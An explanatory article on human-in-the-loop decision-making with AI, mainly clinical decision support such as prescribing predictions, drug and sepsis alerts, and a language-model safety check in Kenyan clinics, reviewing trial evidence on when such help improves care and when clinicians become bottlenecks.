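# Human-in-the-loop decisions with AI: when help at the moment of choice improves them and when people become the bottleneck

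## How people and AI systems share a decision

In human-in-the-loop decision-making, an AI system's output takes effect only after a person acts on it or approves it. For example, a hospital computer warns a doctor about a drug order, and the doctor decides whether to change it. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) asks a programmer for permission to continue. The AI may be a simple statistical predictor or a large language model of the kind behind chatbots. People keep the final say partly in the hope that they and the AI will catch each other's mistakes. But each can also introduce errors into the other's correct work, and the work may have to wait while the person decides.

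### One prescription, four arrangements

A patient comes to a general practitioner with pain on urination. The cause may be a bacterial infection of the urinary tract, which an antibiotic would treat. It may also be bladder stones or an overactive bladder, in which case the drug does the patient no good and adds to antibiotic resistance. A hospital laboratory can test a urine sample for infection, but the result takes about three days, nearly as long as a full course of treatment, so the doctor must decide whether to prescribe before it arrives. Ribers and Ullrich studied this choice in Danish primary care in *Machine learning and physician prescribing*. It is a good example because the laboratory result later shows whether the patient had an infection.

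If the doctor decides alone, the only evidence available during the consultation is the patient's account of the pain and perhaps a quick dipstick test, which is often wrong.

In decision support, software gives the doctor a prediction and the doctor decides. Ribers and Ullrich built their predictions from Danish administrative records, including age, past prescriptions, earlier laboratory results, employment and education. The doctor's screen might show a 60% chance of bacterial infection, which the doctor weighs against what the patient has just described. Point-of-decision delivery means showing the prediction while the doctor is choosing, without the doctor having to ask for it. A monthly summary would arrive too late to inform this patient's treatment.

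Selective automation divides patients between an algorithm and a doctor. Under the rule that Ribers and Ullrich examined, patients with a low predicted risk wait for laboratory results, patients with a high predicted risk get an antibiotic immediately, and the doctor decides for everyone in between. Utah uses a version of this approach for prescription renewals, in which an AI platform from the company Doctronic handles routine requests and refers complex ones to clinicians, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

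In decision replacement, the AI decides every case, and no person reviews its decisions before they take effect. If the AI prescribes drugs, a doctor may still audit the prescriptions a week later. The audit can improve the system for future patients, but it comes too late to change the prescriptions of patients who have already taken the drugs.

The same kind of decision can move from one arrangement to another. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes a three-stage Utah pilot, announced by the company Nolla Health in October 2026, in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, a physician still reviews every case, at least weekly, but only after the AI has issued the prescription,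 so the arrangement is no longer human-in-the-loop. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

### Approving an action and being able to stop one

In everyday use, "human in the loop" covers much more than this. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* listed three meanings: an AI assists a person, an AI hands over to a person at key moments such as entering payment details, or a person checks the AI's finished work. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that the phrase reassures people without specifying what the human does. One question they would ask about any such system is whether it acts unless someone stops it or only when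 someone tells it to.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a human in the loop as someone without whose contribution the process produces no effective decision. A human *on* the loop can step in to stop or change a process that runs by default. Suppose an AI has drafted an antibiotic prescription and the doctor has gone to lunch. If the software needs a signature, the doctor is in the loop and the patient waits. If it sends the prescription after ten minutes unless the doctor cancels, the doctor is on the loop and the patient gets the drug. Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role differs in kind between these two designs, although a well-known scale of automation levels places them next to each other, as if one were just slightly more automated.

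Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee that the person reviews what they approve. A doctor who clicks "approve" on every draft without reading it is in the loop by this definition but contributes nothing. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared supervisor who can intervene may protect people better than such a doctor, which matters for laws that require human oversight.

Some writers define "human-in-the-loop" more narrowly. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves the term for systems that run a process themselves under human control, and uses "AI-in-the-loop" when a person decides with the AI's help. The broader usage of "human-in-the-loop" covers both, provided that nothing happens until the person acts.

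### Work that waits, and work that gets worse

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends requiring a person's approval for separate actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, because the person then has time to evaluate the machine's suggestion. With shorter gaps or more cases, the person becomes a bottleneck, the step whose capacity limits the whole process. If a clinic's software can assess a thousand patients an hour and its doctors can see twenty, speeding up the software will not get anyone treated sooner.

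*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) puts this time limit into a simple model. Let *G* be the number of AI outputs that need checking, and *m* the share of the checking that software can do. The rest needs people, at a cost of *κ* units of human capacity per output, and the organisation has *V* units available. When *V* is too small to cover everything,

checked share = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κG*).

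If software handles 20% of the checking and there are enough people to check half of the remainder, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the AI then produces twice as much and the staff stays the same, people can check only a quarter of the remainder, and the checked share falls to 40%. If the organisation requires approval for every output, either the other 60% waits in a queue or the reviewers hurry.

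People can also limit the quality of a decision by rejecting good AI advice or approving bad output. Hurried reviewers do this, but it can happen even when no work is waiting. Over-reliance, also known as automation bias, means following AI advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the AI did not flag it. For example, a doctor might prescribe because the screen shows a high risk, although the patient's story clearly points to something else. Under-reliance means giving the advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, as when a doctor ignores a prediction that is usually better than their own guess.

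A more accurate AI does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that the remaining errors are rarer, and human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare things. A larger volume of cases can also offset the gain in accuracy. In the paper's example, AI helps applicants send three times as many applications to a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half, since 3 × ½ = 1.5. A second AI could check the first, but if a person must answer for the outcome, someone has to verify the second AI's work too, so human capacity again limits how much can be reviewed.

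### Better than the doctor, worse than the software

Whether the person and the AI do well together depends on what one compares them with. Take these invented figures for the antibiotic decision.

| Who decides | Correct decisions per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 70 |
| AI alone | 85 |
| Doctor with AI | 80 |

The doctor does better with the AI than without it, which is augmentation. Synergy is a harder test: the pair must beat both the doctor alone and the AI alone, and here it falls five patients short of the AI. These are the definitions in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of experiments. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) gives them in symbols. If *X* is the correct answer, *H* the person's own answer, *A* the AI's answer and *F* the final one, synergy requires

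Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*H* = *X*) and Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*A* = *X*).

Augmentation requires only the first inequality. A hospital that compared its doctors' scores before and after buying the software would see a rise from 70 to 80 and call the purchase a success. It would miss the AI's score of 85 unless it also tested the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled published experiments and found the same pattern, on average, as in the table.

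Suppose an AI is right for 85 of 100 patients, and a doctor overrules it for 17 of the 100. The doctor corrects 6 of the AI's mistakes but replaces 11 right answers with wrong ones, so the final decision is right for 80 patients (85 + 6 − 11), five fewer than with the AI alone. The doctor also accepts the AI's other 9 mistakes. The same doctor therefore relies on the AI too much for some patients and too little for others, and an instruction to trust it more, or less, would help with one group and hurt with the other.

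There are only two options, prescribe or wait, so whenever the doctor overrules the AI, exactly one of them is right. Synergy therefore requires the doctor to be right in more than half of those disagreements, since otherwise the pair does no better than the AI alone. Even a good doctor can't achieve this without being able to spot the cases the AI gets wrong.

The best reason to expect that is private information, meaning what the person knows about a case and the AI does not. Ribers and Ullrich note that "pain" is hard to record as data, because a doctor has to learn its nature, severity, location and timing through conversation. Drug Topics (2026) gave another example from Utah's renewal programme, where Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but a pharmacist can. Private information doesn't improve decisions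 if the doctor ignores it whenever it conflicts with the AI's recommendation.

The doctor also needs to know how much weight to give the prediction, which is easier when predictions are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the event happens. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 70%, about 70% turn out to have the infection. Selective automation depends on calibration even more. Suppose a clinic sends home every patient with a predicted risk below 5%. If 20% of those patients are actually infected, many infected patients will wait three days for treatment without a doctor having had the chance to notice.

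### Reasons to keep a person that accuracy does not capture

On accuracy alone, the clinic in the table should let the software decide, but accountability is one good reason it might still refuse. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes the appeal of having a human present when an autonomous system could do harm, since someone who would bear the consequences of a mistake has an incentive to prevent it. Wilson and colleagues are more suspicious, drawing on Green's earlier argument that oversight policies can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then escape responsibility for the harm. Accountability also doesn't always require a person at every decision. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's 2026 *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla, patients whom the technology physically harms can still seek remedies from the company under any law the agreement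 does not expressly waive.

Some choices also depend on contestable values. A prediction gives the probability *p* that the patient has an infection, but not how high *p* should be before the doctor prescribes. Suppose one doctor thinks that leaving an infected patient untreated for three days is four times as bad as an unnecessary course of antibiotics. That doctor should prescribe when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 20%. Another doctor, more worried about resistance, thinks the two errors are equally bad and sets the threshold at 50%. A patient with a 30% risk would get antibiotics only from the first doctor, even though the two agree on every fact. In *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill*, Ullrich and Ribers treat general practitioners as differing in how they trade resistance against cure, as well as in diagnostic skill. Software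 that prescribes automatically also uses a threshold that somebody chose. Keeping a doctor in each case leaves that judgement with someone the patient can argue with, but it means that similar patients are treated differently.

Rare cases unlike the AI's training data are another reason to keep a person involved. A bladder tumour, for example, can produce the same symptoms as an infection. A model that predicts only whether the laboratory will find bacteria may correctly predict that it won't and still miss the tumour, which a doctor might consider. But this argument assumes that someone who spends most of the day agreeing with the software will still be alert and skilled when a rare case arrives.

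*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the first clear explanation of why it is a mistake to assume that people can reliably supervise an automatic system. In industrial plants and aircraft flight decks, designers automated what they could and left the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. But even a highly motivated person, Bainbridge wrote, cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

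Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be good at running the process by hand, and operators usually have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

The most serious irony Bainbridge described is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, Bainbridge asked, how can the operator tell which of the computer's decisions are acceptable? Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", but still expected people to remain, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no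 human component. Bainbridge also warned that the most reliable systems might need the largest investment in training, since their operators would get so little practice on the job.

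## Hospital reminders and drug alerts

In a hospital with computerised alerts, software checks the doctor's work and interrupts when something looks wrong. This reverses the arrangement Bainbridge described, in which operators watched an automatic system in case it failed. Hospitals have tested this kind of help at the moment of decision for longer than any other field, in more than a hundred controlled trials. The alerts usually change what doctors do, but only a little, and there is much less evidence that they improve patients' health.

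### From the order to the override

Suppose a doctor orders amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. When the doctor enters the order, the software compares the drug with the allergy list and applies a rule that someone wrote in advance. If the drug belongs to a family on the list, a warning pops up over the order screen. The doctor can cancel the order, choose another drug, or override the alert and let the order go ahead. Some systems also ask for a reason, usually from a drop-down menu.

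The doctor may have a good reason to override the alert. For example, the patient may have just mentioned taking amoxicillin last year without any trouble. The alert system doesn't have this information, and unless someone adds it to the record, the same alert will appear the next time anyone prescribes the drug.

Designers decide how hard an alert is to ignore. An *interruptive* alert stops all other work on the screen until the user acknowledges or dismisses it. A *push* alert appears in full without a click, while a *pull* alert appears only when the user clicks a link or icon. Designers also decide when an alert appears, and they can choose the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a prompt for physicians to verify the medicines a patient took at home. It fired when a physician opened the task before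 the pharmacist had finished their part, so the physician could do nothing useful in response.

### How much reminders change care

*Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) reviewed 70 randomised studies published up to 2003 and found that decision support significantly improved practice in 68% of them. The review examined 15 features that might explain success, and automatic delivery stood out. Of the systems that gave clinicians advice automatically, 75% succeeded, compared with none of those where clinicians had to look for it.

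Four features independently predicted success: automatic delivery, advice at the time and place of the decision, a recommendation rather than just an assessment, and use of a computer. Of the 32 systems with all four, 30 succeeded. Kawamoto and colleagues thought these features worked by reducing the effort of getting advice and acting on it.

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) measured the size of the improvements, which a count of successes doesn't show, by pooling 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients. On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical comparison group, 39% of patients received that care, so a typical system would raise the share to about 45%.

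The gains varied widely around the average. In the most successful quarter of trials, they ranged from 10 to 62 points, and about three quarters of the variation between trials reflected real differences rather than chance (I² = 76%). Effects on health were much smaller, with a median improvement of 0.3 points in the 30 trials that reported endpoints such as blood pressure control.

Kwan and colleagues also checked whether particular features were associated with larger gains, and their results look quite different from the earlier review's. The table's middle column compares how often trials succeeded with and without each feature, and the last column compares how many more patients got the recommended care. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

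| Feature | Difference in success rate, Kawamoto (points) | Difference in care received, Kwan (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice appears automatically | 75 (37 to 84) | 2.4 (−3.5 to 8.2) |
| Doctor must record a reason for not following it | 41 (19 to 54) | 4.8 (0.1 to 9.6) |
| Gives a recommendation | 35 (8 to 58) | 0 (−4.4 to 4.5) |

The 2.4 in the first row is weak evidence against automatic delivery, because only 13 trials in that comparison used pull alerts. Kwan's review also can't show whether advice works better during the decision than afterwards, because it included only systems that gave advice on screen during the patient's care.

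Garg (2005) found that 73% of trials succeeded with automatic prompts and 47% when users had to activate the system, a much smaller gap than Kawamoto's. It also found that trials run by the software's own developers succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 28% of other trials. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (2013), an analysis of 162 trials, found that advice inside charting or ordering screens was less likely to work (odds ratio 0.37), whereas Kawamoto's review had found the opposite. Perhaps those screens had since filled up with other alerts. Systems that required a reason for an override were more likely to work in the 2013 analysis too, although the estimate was very imprecise (odds ratio 11, confidence interval 2 to 64).

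The Kawamoto and Kwan reviews are now mostly out of date. Kwan's search ended in August 2019, and in two thirds of the trials the software used at most one fact about the patient. Modern AI can use far more, but Kwan and colleagues expected even the best algorithms to run into the same limit, because their output would still reach doctors through alerts. Doctors often don't use what they are shown. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, put average uptake at 34%, though only about one in eight otherwise eligible studies had reported uptake.

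### One true alert in twelve

The override rate is the usual measure of non-use for drug alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review, reports override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems for drug-interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. It also describes an academic medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts.

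Most alerts can be false even when the rule behind them is fairly accurate. Suppose 1 order in 100 is dangerous. The alert has 90% sensitivity, so it fires for 90% of dangerous orders, and 90% specificity, so it stays silent for 90% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 orders:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Safe (9,900) | 990 | 8,910 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are true, or about 8%. In symbols, if *p* is the share of orders that are dangerous,

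share of alerts that are true = *p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)].

Catching more of the dangerous orders hardly changes this. With 99% sensitivity, 9% of alerts would be true. With 99% specificity instead, there would be only 99 false alarms, and 48% of alerts would be true. When dangerous orders are rare, even a small error rate on the many safe ones can produce more false alarms than true ones, so a designer who wants doctors to take alerts seriously should reduce false alarms first.

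A perfect doctor in this example would override 990 of the 1,080 alerts, or 92%, so a high override rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) likewise notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision. But a hospital that tracks only override rates can't distinguish the perfect doctor from a tired one who accepts 90 alerts at random. Both override 92% of alerts, but the tired doctor stops, on average, only seven or eight of the 90 dangerous orders, while the perfect doctor stops them all.

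Alert fatigue is the decline in clinicians' attention that follows many warnings, most of them unimportant. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) explains it as a shift from thinking about each alert to dismissing alerts by habit. The review cites a study in British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift overrode alerts more often and reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who got fewer than 10. The study was cross-sectional and relied partly on self-reports, so it can't show that the alerts caused these differences.

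Doctors can also have sensible reasons for overriding repeated alerts more often. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), each additional alert made an override more likely, but many of the alerts were for refills of painkillers that the patient might already have taken without harm. The study suggests letting doctors "snooze" such an alert for a year.

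Alert fatigue is easy to miss in a trial that compares one new alert with usual care. If the new alert makes doctors slightly less attentive to the hospital's other alerts, the harm falls on patients the trial may not count. Only 15% of the trials in Kwan's review mentioned alert fatigue in their design. Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity, requiring reasons only for the serious ones, and using machine learning to hide alerts that a particular doctor tends to reject. The 2026 review found that each was feasible at single sites. I worry less about the accuracy of the machine learning approach than about its training data, because a doctor's habit of rejecting an alert may itself result from fatigue.

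### Predicting sepsis

A predictive alert estimates the chance of a condition that nobody has diagnosed yet, whereas a rule-based alert responds to something already in the record. Hospitals use predictive alerts mainly for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs and needs quick treatment.

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model scored a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.63), where guessing would achieve 50%. It triggered alerts for 18%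 of hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the hospitalisations it flagged involved sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics, the group a warning could have helped most.

Epic had reported figures of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, part of the difference was that Epic dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model can score well on that definition by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried, but alerting that doctor adds little.

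Epic's second version is much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But sepsis is rare, which still limits how accurate the alerts can be. At the site with the best score, fewer than 2% of visits involved sepsis, and with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 20% of flagged patients had it. Across the four systems, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

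More information about each patient may help. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) lists an early pilot that added a language model to a sepsis predictor, in which 32–36% of alerts were true. Clinics in Kenya have built an alert system around a language model.

None of these accuracy figures show whether patients do better when doctors get the alerts. In the best-known attempt to find out, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a machine-learning system from Johns Hopkins University, at five hospitals that monitored about 590,000 patients. Among patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they had received antibiotics, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. This difference is adjusted for how ill the patients were.

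That is a large difference, but nobody assigned patients at random to a quick or slow response. Clinicians may respond faster when the ward is quiet or the symptoms are typical, and those patients might have done better anyway. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the hospital recorded. Both groups also had alerts, so the comparison doesn't directly show how either would have fared without TREWS.

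Randomised evidence is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only 3 of 11 studies in emergency care looked beyond diagnostic accuracy. One was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% of those given standard care.

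### A kidney alert, tested at random

Research on alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, shows how much results can depend on study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024) counted ten non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. The three earlier randomised trials had less encouraging results, with signs of harm in some groups.

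*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports the most troubling of these trials, which included 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The alert responded to a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear from the blood, and made no forecast. It fired when creatinine had risen by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to 1.5 times its lowest level of the past week. The software randomly assigned each eligible patient to alerts or usual care when a clinician opened the patient's chart. In the alert group, everyone who could place orders saw a pop-up when they opened the chart. Anyone who agreed or disagreed with the alert did not see it again for 48 hours.

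Clinicians noticed the alerts. They recorded the kidney injury for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% in the usual-care group, and ordered slightly more fluids and urine tests for the alert group. But within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe injury, compared with 20.9% under usual care.

In the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group died within 14 days, against 8.6% of the usual-care group. Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause, but extra fluids, the type of clinician who received the alert, and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. They suggested that the pop-ups might have distracted clinicians from more important care, or pushed them to act when nothing was needed.

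This result could still be a fluke, because it rests on 92 deaths and the researchers separated teaching from non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the data. They called the finding hypothesis-generating and warned against blaming non-teaching hospitals as such. But chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (*P* = 0.003), and the death rate under usual care matched those hospitals' rate from two years before the trial. The ethics boards had waived patients' consent partly because a pop-up seemed unlikely to affect anyone's welfare.

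Later evidence is less alarming. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury and less use of painkillers that can harm the kidneys, but not with lower mortality.

The alert in the 2021 trial told clinicians that a patient had a kidney injury and offered a standard list of tests, but recommended nothing specific to that patient. A follow-up trial targeted more than 5,000 patients taking drugs that might worsen the injury. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that clinicians who received these alerts stopped the drugs more often. Outcomes improved in one subgroup, but this finding needs the same caution as the finding on deaths in the two non-teaching hospitals.

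## An AI safety check in Kenyan clinics

The kidney alerts responded to a single blood value. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has built a tool called AI Consult, whose alerts come from a large language model that reads everything the clinician has typed about a visit. Penda has also changed when the advice arrives, which makes AI Consult the closest thing to a real-world test of timing. In two large studies, clinicians with the tool wrote notes that were rated higher than those of clinicians without it, but neither study detected a benefit to patients.

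Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training plus an internship and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor present. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one of them, Vyonne Njeri, whose team may see five or six patients an hour. Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. Then a yellow box on the screen suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

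### From a button to a background check

Penda's first system, built in 2019 and 2020, used decision trees in the electronic record, not AI, to remind clinicians what the guidelines recommended for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, although Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. But the system gave no guidance on conditions without a decision tree, and clinicians still made many mistakes in taking histories, diagnosing and choosing treatments.

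In February 2024 Penda added a software button that let clinicians send a patient's record, without identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model for comments on the case. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Korom and colleagues put adoption at about 60%, which left about two in five visits without a check.

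Clinicians liked the button but preferred short answers, choosing a one-paragraph summary for 61% of requests and the comprehensive version for 15%. They also tended not to ask when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness in a safety check, because a clinician who is confident and wrong has no reason to press the button.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which a clinician had used the button to ask for advice. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of these visits, but clinicians changed nothing in 62%. The model occasionally misread local shorthand, for example by interpreting "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision.

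Clinicians also seemed to follow bad advice more readily than good advice. They fully or partly adopted 58% of the 115 harmful recommendations, but the tool removed or reduced the danger in only 22% of the cases where the clinician's own note contained one. The reviewers' counting method may partly explain this gap. When the researchers re-examined the recommendations flagged as major concerns, they found that most supported or failed to flag a mistake already in the note. A clinician who ignored the tool could therefore count as having followed harmful advice.

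In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a check that runs in the background of every visit. The software calls the model whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to another part of the screen. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
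- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can leave the plan unchanged after any of these, so AI Consult remains decision support. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood count also showed anaemia. After the tool flagged the omission, the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

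Penda decided that missing vital signs deserved a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Incomplete patient histories also triggered red alerts at first, but these alerts were so frequent that Penda relaxed the threshold to avoid alert fatigue. It also stopped the tool from asking for children's blood pressure, which its clinics don't routinely measure.

### Advice that arrives too late

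Penda first considered running the check only when a patient left the consulting room for the pharmacy or laboratory. This would have meant fewer calls to the model and a more complete record for each check. But in testing, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient by then. If the tool disagreed, they had to take back what they had said, and this awkwardness made the advice less useful.

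Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had moved on. Alerts appeared only once the clinician typed, so a patient might collect an antibiotic before the software could flag the prescription. Penda coached these clinicians to write during the visit, so that alerts would appear while they were still deciding on treatment. This was a major change for some of them.

Advice can also come too early. In one test version, acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving the field the clinician was still working in. The software then checked the unfinished entry and produced another red alert, and the cycle repeated. Penda's engineers changed the trigger to prevent this.

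Speed matters for the same reason. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do better on difficult health questions, but Penda chose GPT-4o because it answered quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slow model spots 85% of errors but answers in time in only 60% of visits, while a fast one spots 70% and answers in time in 90%. If each model is equally accurate whether or not it answers in time, the slow one catches 51% of errors in time (0.85 × 0.60) and the fast one catches 63% (0.70 × 0.90). Penda's preference for speed rests on its experience in testing, because its studies compared clinicians with and without the tool, not fast models with slow ones. The balance also changes as fast models improve, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

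Response times rose sharply when many clinicians began using the tool at once, and Penda had to rewrite the software to bring the average below three seconds. An early version also showed nothing when it found no problem, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. They now see a green tick when they can carry on.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

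February was an induction period. In March, Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. It coached clinicians, had a respected colleague at each clinic promote the tool, and told each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved. The table gives the relative reduction in errors in each period, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of error | Reduction in February | Reduction from March | Number needed to treat, from March |
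|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) | 13.9 |

The number needed to treat is the number of visits the tool must cover to prevent one error, or 1 divided by the absolute reduction in the error rate. For treatment errors it was 13.9, which means the rate fell by 7.2 percentage points. Combined with the 13% relative reduction, this implies that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and just under 50% with it.

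In February, clinicians with the tool often ignored it. At the start, 35–40% of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the group that couldn't see the alerts. After active deployment began, the figure fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other. But red alerts did not appear reliably in February, and Penda fixed technical faults that month, so coaching alone may not explain the March improvement.

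Clinicians may also have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the *first* check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. The same happened for treatment alerts alone. The first treatment alert responds to a plan the clinician has already entered, so the fall suggests clinicians were writing better plans before getting any advice on them.

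This is encouraging, since Bainbridge expected skills to fade when a machine takes over the work, and here clinicians still make the first attempt themselves. However, the model that gave clinicians feedback was also used to measure their improvement, so they may partly have learned to write in a way that the model rates well. To find out whether they had become better clinicians, Penda would have to take the tool away and have someone else assess their work. Not everyone improved, and among the tenth of clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved, the rate of unresolved alerts rose towards the end of the study.

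Clinicians wrote better notes with the tool, but their visits were longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. A clinician who saw patients back to back would see 3.7 an hour instead of 4.6, so the check could make the clinician a bottleneck at a crowded clinic. The extra time was concentrated in visits where the software ran many checks, and treatment errors also fell the most in those visits.

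When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.23), and only about 38% of patients answered the call. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes and took part in the analysis. The raters did not know which group a visit came from, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have biased their ratings.

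### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a trial designed to measure patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Randomising officers instead of patients meant that nobody had to switch the tool on and off between consultations.

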